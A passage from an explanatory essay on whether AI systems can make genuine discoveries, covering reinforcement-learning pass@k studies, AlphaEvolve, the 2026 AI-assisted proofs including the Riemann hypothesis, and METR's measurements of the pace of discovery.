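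*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measure. It finds that trained models do better than base models at every k when an attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. Given Yue and colleagues' checks by hand, lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of the base models' lead, but those checks covered only a few dozen problems.

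### A second look at the crossing curves

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, the statistician Chen Yang (2026) retested the central finding, that a base model overtakes its trained version at high k. This usually appears on a graph as two curves that cross, and the gap between them at high k is often small. Yang tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and it lost that support once Yang corrected for having run several tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models.

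Length limits also distort the comparison between base and trained models, because base models ramble and a verifier marks an unfinished answer wrong. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 31% of attempts and its trained version in 12%.

Yang then allowed 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the training set of one of the models. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model, at some point between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two with 7 billion did not.

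Training made hard problems easier on average. The losses at high k came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, rather than from a general narrowing. On those problems, the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time, and it usually still failed when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. For example, the base model had solved two particular problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the small models solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none.

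Other recent work still supports sharpening. In Yang's own controlled experiments, models trained by trial and checking fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a model trained on written solutions stayed ahead throughout. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 percentage points on one attempt but dropped from 0.667 to 0.633 with 64. Losing one problem out of 30 would produce that drop, so it is weak evidence by itself. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a theorem that once a model's strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. But the proof assumes that training only shifts probability among strategies the base model already has, which is the point in dispute.

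### Twenty steps

Every string of words has some probability under a language model, however small. In that sense the proof of any theorem is "already in the base model", along with all the wrong proofs. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the model has to get all of them right, and its chance is the same at each one:

| Chance of choosing each step rightly | Chance of a complete solution |
|---|---|
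| 25% | about 1 in a trillion |
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 70% | about 1 in 1,250 |
| 90% | 12%, or about 1 in 8 |

Training that moved a model from the top row to the bottom would add no step that the model couldn't already take, so calling it "mere sharpening" is accurate. But that description leaves out the more important effect, which is that a problem nobody could ever have solved with that model would now take a few minutes.

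Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that random typing would find any solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024. That is a fair answer for the problems they tested. They would have recorded a problem in the top row as unsolved.

A model in the top row of the table would never produce a success to learn from, but training could start on shorter problems. At 25% per step, a three-step solution works once in 64 attempts, so a group of eight attempts contains a success about 12% of the time. If the model gets better at choosing steps on these problems, and longer problems involve the same kinds of steps, it can then start to solve those too.

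### Evidence that practice can build something new

Some longer and better-planned training runs have widened the range of problems that models can solve. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), trained a small model for much longer than usual, and it then solved some problems that its base model had failed even after many attempts. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), these gains came on tasks the base model was poor at, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* also trained a model in stages until it fully solved a family of made-up puzzles that called for new strategies. The ProRL model is one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test on competition problems, so the same training may have widened its range in one area and narrowed it in another.

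*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a fair number of the problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that training corrected a base model's first-choice answers to 29 easier school problems, but the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts before training.

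Nobody can be sure what an ordinary model's pretraining text contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a tiny world whose rules replace one string of letters with another. For example, one rule shortens "ae" to "c" and another shortens "bc" to "a". They pretrained a small model on random chains of these replacements, then gave it long strings to shorten to a single target letter. They rewarded it only for reaching the target in the right format. They also limited the length of its output, so that on harder problems a solution written one replacement at a time wouldn't fit.

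On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", which the pretraining text never did. The reward didn't require these shortcuts to be valid, but most of them were. A comparison model, trained only on its own successful attempts, learned many more invalid shortcuts, because its training didn't discourage mistakes that also appeared in failed attempts.

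The effect also appeared when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, had to simplify logic circuits. The model even used a shortcut that was in none of its examples and wasn't needed for any training problem, and it did so correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

This is the best evidence in the dispute, though the difficulty was partly artificial. With more room to write, the pretrained model might have solved the hard problems one step at a time. Training by trial and checking gave it a shorter method. Mathematicians count a similar gain as progress when they turn a long argument into a lemma.

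Whether practice can teach a model to combine skills seems to depend on what it practises. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning could teach models that knew two operations to apply one to the result of the other. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three to 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that practice extended the chains a model could solve from two parts to as many as five, but only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part problems. Without those examples it didn't improve, even though it had the separate skills.

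### OMEGA and Boden's three kinds

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *OMEGA* benchmark around Boden's three kinds of creativity: exploratory, combinational and transformational. They wrote 40 templates that generate problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems at a time.

To test exploration, the model was trained on easy versions of a problem and then tested on harder ones. On one kind of logic puzzle, its accuracy started at about 30%. Training raised it by 61 percentage points on new puzzles of the same difficulty as the training puzzles, and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, accuracy on harder problems rose by only 8 points.

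To test combination, the model was trained on two skills separately and then tested on problems that needed both. It often became good at each skill, but its scores on the combined problems mostly rose by a few points or not at all. For example, training on finding common divisors and on finding the roots of polynomials did not improve its scores on problems that required both.

For transformation, the familiar method no longer worked and the model had to find another. It might practise solving equations by testing likely fractions, and then have to solve

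x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

No fraction solves this equation. Substituting x = t − 2/t cancels most of the terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4, so the original equation has the real root ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. After training, accuracy on problems of this type usually stayed near zero. On one set, about the rank of matrices, accuracy was 70% before training and 30 points lower afterward.

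This result is weak evidence that practice helps with exploring but fails at transforming, because the design almost guarantees it. The training rewarded the familiar method a thousand times and never rewarded leaving it. A student drilled in the same way would probably do the same. The substitution also isn't a transformation in Boden's sense, since it is an old technique that changes no rules of algebra. OMEGA shows that narrow practice doesn't make a small model flexible, but it doesn't test what varied practice would do for a large one.

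### Searching at the time of use

A system can also try and check without any further training. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, leaves the language model's internal numbers unchanged and runs the trials while working on the problem. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scorer, which is a program that runs each candidate and gives it a number.
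2. The language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
3. The scorer runs these and ranks them.
4. The highest-scoring programs become the material for the next round.

The programs usually search for a solution rather than describe one directly, and each has perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far. One slow, computationally intensive call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little computation. FunSearch, the earlier Google DeepMind system, evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples.

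AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice reduces the 4×4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 grid sizes, matched the best known method in 38 and beat it in 14.

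Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It rediscovered the best known answer to most of them and improved on it for several. For one problem, about sets in finite geometries, it wrote a general construction, a second AI system proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form a computer could check. Outside pure mathematics, AlphaEvolve has improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, simplified a circuit design and sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

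Beating the published record on one easy problem cost only a few dollars in calls to a small model. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a much simpler imitation that consists of a single script and broke ten records for packing circles for a total of $28.

The method also has limits. It works best when the score improves gradually, so the system can tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one, and it sometimes missed answers people had already found. It also depends on whoever writes the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts in other projects spent many months working out what to ask AlphaEvolve to optimise.

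### Whose success is it?

People who think the written record can teach discovery can cite AlphaEvolve as evidence. Random changes to a program nearly always break it, but the language model's changes are good enough that a few thousand suffice. The model learned what a sensible change to a search method looks like for this problem from code and papers that people had written, not from a scorer.

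A sceptic can cite the same result as support. The 48-step method was in no text, and without the scorer the model would have had no reliable way to recognise it among the thousands of plausible programs it produced. On this reading, the discovery came from checking guesses that the model had learned to make from text, as the sceptic said it would have to.

Both interpretations fit AlphaEvolve's results, as they did FunSearch's. The results show that a scorer can help supply what the text leaves out, but not that training on text alone is enough.

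Researchers can measure how much the text contributes by keeping the checking the same and changing the model. When Georgiev and colleagues did this on one of their easy problems, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls as the stronger one, and on a harder problem it never found the most elaborate constructions. Better models therefore reduce the searching needed, and on hard problems they may determine whether the search succeeds at all. However, a stronger model may also differ in its training by trial and checking, not only in its training on text.

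Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a cleaner test in their invented world. They pretrained two models on text with about the same proportion of shortening steps. In one text these steps tended to follow one another in sustained runs, and in the other they were more scattered. Both models then received the same reinforcement learning. Only the model pretrained on the sustained runs went on to develop the combined steps reliably. It benefited from examples of procedures carried through, which is the part of discovery that published papers most often leave out.

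Checking answers also can't make up for a question no one has asked. AlphaEvolve could look for a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications because they are easy to count. In 1907, a scorer that rewarded a closer fit to Mercury's orbit would have given a high score to the extra planet astronomers had already proposed.

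## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show about novelty?

Mathematicians have written down thousands of precise questions they could not answer, and a proof checker can distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct. In 2026, AI systems began to answer some of the famous ones. Williams lists the main events. In May, OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and in October it released 706 results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

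The answers are new, but mathematicians disagree about whether the ideas behind them are. The most useful case is a less famous result from August, because Anthropic published a detailed account of how its model reached it.

### Two thirds of the zeros

The Riemann zeta function takes a point on a plane and returns a number. Leaving aside some zeros that mathematicians understand completely, the function is zero at infinitely many points in a vertical strip, and the positions of these points determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that they all lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Long before anyone could prove this for all the zeros, mathematicians proved it for a share of them. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, gives the history:

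| Year | Who | Share proved to lie on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Atle Selberg | more than zero, but very small |
| 1974 | Norman Levinson | 33.3% |
| 1989 | Brian Conrey | 40% |
| 2020 | Kyle Pratt and three colleagues | 41.6% |
| 2026 | Claude | 67.2% |

Every improvement from 1974 to 2020 refined Levinson's method. Claude's result came from a different line of work, which Hugh Montgomery began in 1973.

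Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and asked how many zeros are simple, meaning they count only once. (The equation x² = 0 has the solution 0 twice, so that solution isn't simple.) If a zero counts m times, then 2m − m² is 1 when m is 1, 0 when m is 2, and negative when m is larger. The sum of 2m − m² over the distinct zeros is therefore at most the number of simple ones. For 300 zeros, counting repeats, the 2m terms add up to 600. Montgomery used the prime numbers to show that the m² terms add up to at most about 400, so at least about 200 of the zeros, or two thirds, are simple.

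He needed the Riemann hypothesis for only part of this argument. His calculation equates a sum over prime numbers, which requires no assumption, with a sum over pairs of zeros. But zeros off the line can add terms with the wrong sign to the sum over pairs, which ruins the count. In the 2020s, several mathematicians worked out how much of the argument holds without the hypothesis. Two of them, Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya, identified the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow if someone removed it.

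Claude removed it by treating all the zeros together instead of term by term:

1. It chose a finite family of functions and built a matrix, a square table of numbers, that records how the zeros act on each pair of them.
2. Each zero on the line gives the matrix at most one positive direction. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair gives it one positive and one negative direction. Enrico Bombieri had used the negative directions to count zeros off the line in a paper of 2000.
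3. The primes determine two facts about the matrix's eigenvalues, the numbers that measure how much it stretches in each direction. For 300 zeros, the eigenvalues add up to about 300 and their squares to about 400.
4. An inequality about matrices turns these facts into a minimum number of zeros on the line. It takes four times the first total, which is 1,200. It subtracts at most 600, however the zeros divide between on and off the line, and then subtracts the 400. At least 200 zeros are left.

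This is the same two thirds that Montgomery found, but without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. *67% of the zeroes are on the line*, a short note for specialists, reports that a better choice of functions raised the share to 3/2 − (1/√2) cot(1/√2), or about 67.25%. That number was also already in print, since Montgomery and a colleague had reached it for simple zeros in 1975, again by assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

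The problem, the information about primes, the link between negative directions and stray zeros, and the final constant all came from the literature. Claude's abstract calls the new ingredient a "linear-algebraic reading" of a sum that others had studied. Anthropic describes the decisive step as having the "courage" to treat the whole space at once, positive and negative directions together. The word fits because the step uses standard tools, yet apparently nobody had tried it.

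James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*) that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Anthropic thanks Conrey and Goldston for examining the paper but quotes neither.

Claude's idea is also narrow. It gets almost everything it can out of the known facts about pairs of zeros. By Claude's calculation, no argument of this kind could prove that more than about 68.2% of the zeros are simple. The method also cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis, because its inputs hold for some related functions that have zeros off the critical line.

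### How the model reached it

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each worked on part of the problem. They wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. The whole effort produced 31 million tokens, about as much text as 230 books. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

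Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of about three and a half hours of work by one subagent. The coordinating Claude had told it to use the negative directions to limit the number of zeros off the line, but that didn't work. The subagent then used the same object the other way round and reached a bound of one half by a route that its instructions hadn't suggested. Another run reached two thirds. According to Anthropic's contents list for the published records, the one-half subagent studied pairs of zeros off the line numerically, found the inequality, tested it on real zeros and only then applied it.

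This resembles Krebs's work on urea, where the useful result also came from an experiment with a different aim. The subagent's exported transcript includes steps that published papers leave out, but it omits the model's private reasoning. Like Krebs's notebooks, it therefore records actions much more fully than the thinking behind them.

Claude's search was large by human standards but tiny compared with the number of possible combinations. Claude succeeded after hundreds of failures, while FunSearch needed millions of samples from a weaker model. This suggests that Claude had learned something about which ideas were worth trying. Anthropic's account can't show whether it learned this from papers or from practice with verifiers, since models of 2026 have had both.

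Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the result is evidence of real research ability, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". He has a point, since Sumner had asked for something else and Claude arrived by itself at a question it could answer. But Claude didn't have to invent that question, because mathematicians had been trying to raise the share since 1942, and Goldston and Suriajaya had published almost exactly the problem it solved.

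Before announcing the result, Claude had subagents look for counterexamples and prove the theorem again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already proved it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument, and Claude and another employee wrote a version that the proof checker Lean accepted.

### A proof in 17 million lines

In August, Scientific American reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been the week before. Maynard saw no way to get from Claude's method to a proof. He was right about the method, and the proof that came three months later used a different one.

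Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that Alpöge's argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier, related problem, in which finite number systems replace the whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

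Nobody knew how to imitate this with ordinary whole numbers, because being zero "ten times over" has no obvious meaning there. The new proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each link in the chain takes the place of one more repeat. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing the chain's length, which is about √X links for a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand links for primes up to a million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, in which Alpöge wrote that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

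*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first uses the chains to show that a certain sum over primes stays below a limit only slightly larger than √x, over long stretches of numbers. The second shows that this limit would rule out any zero to the right of the critical line. The third uses the symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros on the left, since each would be paired with one on the right. Specialists understand the last two stages well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

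A person contributed far more here than in August. Alpöge chose the problem and, by his own account, spotted the analogy and steered the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. AI had produced some of the literature they drew on. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline starts with an argument that OpenAI released on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement.

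Alpöge released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Lean's standard library, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also compared the library files with the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a quietly altered definition. People therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before any of them could explain why.

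### Can a proof that nobody understands contain an insight?

Two days after the announcement, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. The Lean code had no comments. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Maier reports that this length surprised Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, more than the proof did. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short note on the ideas "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

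The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that truth is only part of what mathematicians want from a proof. For most of history, someone who proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that make it true, and could explain them to other people, who could then check the argument for themselves. But a machine can check every step of a formal proof without anyone understanding any of them.

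Part of the dispute is about the word "proof". Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks, and mathematicians at several universities have done so, so they aren't just taking Anthropic's word. But rerunning the checks shows them only that the theorem is true, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that this is too little to learn from solving the most famous problem in mathematics.

The word "empty" is harder to defend, because people have already begun to extract ideas from the code. Rubinstein (2026) tracks these efforts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, made with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It has about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original, and has passed the same kinds of check. Almost all of the original was evidently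 padding, repetition or detours.

A complete explanation for human readers is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hard first stage to thirteen statements in classical language, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the rest, but also leaves the hard arithmetic bound unproved. Many mathematicians are interested in the proof, and hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

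RAND's test of conceptual novelty is whether people can build on an idea after hearing it explained. The chain of theta lifts can't be judged by this test yet, because the explanation isn't finished. Williams also thinks no one can say yet whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

Williams quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that either "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or someone must connect two areas that nobody had connected. The first would be conceptual novelty and the second recombination, so Tao's view doesn't decide between them either.

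### A counterexample and a construction

The Erdős result of May is a useful contrast because it disproved a conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a suitably scaled grid has somewhat more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is always below n raised to that power once n is large enough. OpenAI's model showed that for some exponent above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that reach or exceed this bound.

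Disproving the conjecture took only one family of arrangements that violates it, whereas a proof would have had to cover every possible arrangement. Mullainathan credited the model with new abstractions, although finding a counterexample might seem to require only brute search.

Timothy Gowers, who started the Polymath project, discussed the same result in July while commenting on the Leiden Declaration, in which thousands of mathematicians say that credit for mathematics should go only to people. Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Most good papers by people also build on such mathematics. But Gowers also said that nobody had credited, or should credit, the solution itself to a human.

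The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October with a version for Lean, has the clearest testimony in favour of a new idea. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by guessing one value and following the rules from there. But Khot conjectured that no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can.

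Many other problems depend on this one. One is how to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An efficient method found in the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing even a slightly higher percentage is NP-hard, which means no efficient method can do it unless P equals NP.

Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new. Moshkovitz knew the earlier attempts firsthand, so this is much better evidence than an outsider's surprise, though it is still one expert's early opinion. Even a brilliant new construction can stay within an existing theory, and Boden would probably call that exploration.

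People disagree most about how much the AI contributed to the Navier–Stokes result. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster described his and Alpöge's progress on the same problem. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. This history fits Thane Ruthenis's description of the result as "known approaches out of known pieces" better than the Unique Games proof does.

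### New ideas or recombination at scale?

Calling the August result "recombination" tells us little about how novel it is. A sceptic can fairly call it that, because its parts were already in print. But Claude's combination of them raised the proven share by more than 25 percentage points, while specialists refining a single method had raised it by about 8 from 1974 to 2020. Maynard also saw a new idea in the proof. If this is recombination, then the term covers work that the best people in the field would have been proud of, and much of what human mathematicians do.

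Kit Yates (2026) goes further in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggesting that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that looked like a mistake to experts but helped to win the game. The proof was also a surprise. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected one around 2035, according to Mowshowitz, and Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But number theorists can't yet explain why the first stage of the proof works, whereas Go players could soon explain why Move 37 was good.

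Several sceptical claims from earlier in the debate are now false. Claude's theorem is the kind of new connection that Dwarkesh Patel found missing in 2023. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture more than meet Cole Wyeth's demand for a proof of an open conjecture. Claude also found a promising combination after trying hundreds, though Teppo Felin had doubted that a model could pick one out of billions.

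That choice was much safer in mathematics than it would be elsewhere, because a proof checker could reject mistakes quickly. Unlike the filter in the example of five billion pairs, it lets through no bad ideas. A model can therefore be wrong 650 times without misleading anyone, and a proof that passes on the 651st attempt is as trustworthy as one that passes on the first. A chemist would have needed years of experiments to reject 650 wrong ideas about a battery.

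The results also don't test what a model can learn from text alone. The August subagents wrote programs, compared their guesses with real zeros and criticised one another, and in November an expert also guided the work. The results don't give a success rate either, because Anthropic reported how many ideas failed in August but not how many other problems the same model tried and failed to solve.

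People had already asked nearly all of these questions, in 1859, 1946 and 2002, but the answers could still be conceptually new, because new concepts often come from old problems. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group around 1830 while working out which equations a formula can solve, a question others had posed. Mathematicians then used groups to ask questions that nobody before Galois could have stated. The 76,000 lines of the shortened Riemann proof may contain a comparable concept. Lean can't identify it, because Lean checks whether a theorem follows from its definitions, not whether those definitions are worth keeping.

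## Has discovery sped up where answers must be tested in the world?

Discovery may not have sped up in general, despite a run of famous proofs. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for a change of pace in every public record of discoveries they could find. They took January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might start to show. They found that people had since been finding security flaws in software much faster. Progress in mathematics had probably sped up, though it was hard to measure, and there was no clear change in the pace of improvements to algorithms.

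### What METR counted

The rise in security flaws is large even after allowing for the part of 2026 still to come:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | about 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | about 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | about 2.8 times | 11% |
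| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | about 2.5 times | 1% |

These are new facts, the lowest step on the scale of novelty, and many are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of newly recorded flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the number of flaws that attackers had used rose by only 10%. That gap may shrink, because attackers sometimes take years to use a flaw.

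In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics preprints roughly doubled between January and July, but a preprint isn't necessarily a discovery. Lists of open problems are a better guide, though the numbers are small. Since 2019, mathematicians had solved just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100. In the first eight months of 2026, three more were solved in whole or in part, two of them by AI. On another list, of 78 problems in computational geometry, the pace had slowed.

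METR's *Notes* listed no follow-up as of 22 November, but its mathematical part already needs updating. In August, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were open. AI has since helped solve two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

METR followed seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. One is Stockfish, a free chess program. A third party tests each new version by playing 20,000 games against a fixed older version on the same machine, so the results measure only software quality. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign that the rate has changed. Its developers credited a language model in only one update, which made the program 0.6% faster. Another is Gurobi, a commercial program for mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to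 send on each route. Its last four yearly releases were each faster than the one before, by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%.

This evidence of no change is weaker than it sounds. The latest Gurobi release in the series dates from 2025, so it couldn't show an effect that began in 2026. A prize for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia has had no new record since October 2023. AI has set records in two of the other series, which measure how quickly people can train a small language model and an image classifier, but METR couldn't tell whether the overall pace had changed. AI agents collected all the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

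### Why one field and not another?

Easy checking doesn't seem to be enough for AI to speed up discovery. A computer can measure the strength of a new version of Stockfish, the chess engine, without anyone's help, yet Stockfish's progress doesn't appear to have sped up. Easy checking may still be necessary, but METR's comparison can't show whether it is. All three kinds of discovery it covers are fairly easy to check, as is usual in fields with a number that outsiders can track.

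Money may explain some of the difference. Anthropic has promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws, and other AI companies have similar programmes. But METR has no figures for spending by field. It also quotes Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, who thought people had already used a lot of computation on the language-model speed record with little success.

Secrecy is a good explanation for part of the record. A company that finds a cheaper way to train AI has good reason to keep it secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help people develop rival models. That could hide a lot of progress in AI research, but it hardly explains the record for Stockfish, whose code is public.

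Closeness to the training data doesn't neatly separate the fields either. New security flaws often repeat familiar mistakes, which the written record describes in detail. But the record also includes Stockfish's code and years of discussion about improving it.

A model that Cunningham had published in March fits the pattern better. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but AI agents can reach only the low ones. If a share λ of the apples hangs low, the share left on the tree is

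λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts of work that people and agents have done, and r_H and r_A are the speeds at which they pick. Suppose a tree had 100 apples, 20 of them low, and people have picked half of the low ones and half of the high ones. Agents may pick the ten remaining low apples in an afternoon, but then no number of agents will pick the high ones until someone builds a better model.

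The post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* estimates that the agents of March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about a month of professional effort before getting stuck, though it calls this a very loose reading of the evidence. METR was puzzled that the long-running records showed no surge, even though Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. The estimate, if roughly right, would explain this, because an extra month of work is enough to set a record but would hardly show in a chess program that people have been improving for 13 years. METR (2026) also warned in July that people mostly report such attempts when they succeed.

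The model may explain why security flaws are different, although Cunningham and Rush don't make this argument in their note. Stockfish is a single tree that people have picked for years. There are huge numbers of programs to check for flaws, and each is a separate tree that may still have its low apples. A count of flaws adds up the easy finds from all of them. The Erdős problems are a little like this, since there are so many and some have had little attention.

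### More ideas than anyone can test

Biology has no equivalent of the rating that measures the strength of a chess engine like Stockfish. METR notes that other scientists usually judge a biologist's or chemist's work, and they don't use a single number. The best recent evidence about these fields comes from asking the scientists who work in them.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. And 44% said that over the past two years the main obstacle in their research had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data.

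Checking AI's output also used up some of the time saved. Nearly nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and almost half spent more than a quarter. In health and the life sciences, where this share was highest, checking can mean a laboratory test. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The survey also relies on people's beliefs about their own productivity, which may be wrong.

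The size of the backlog does not show how many of the untested ideas are worth spending money on. Codreanu said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the survey did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

### Findings that reached the laboratory

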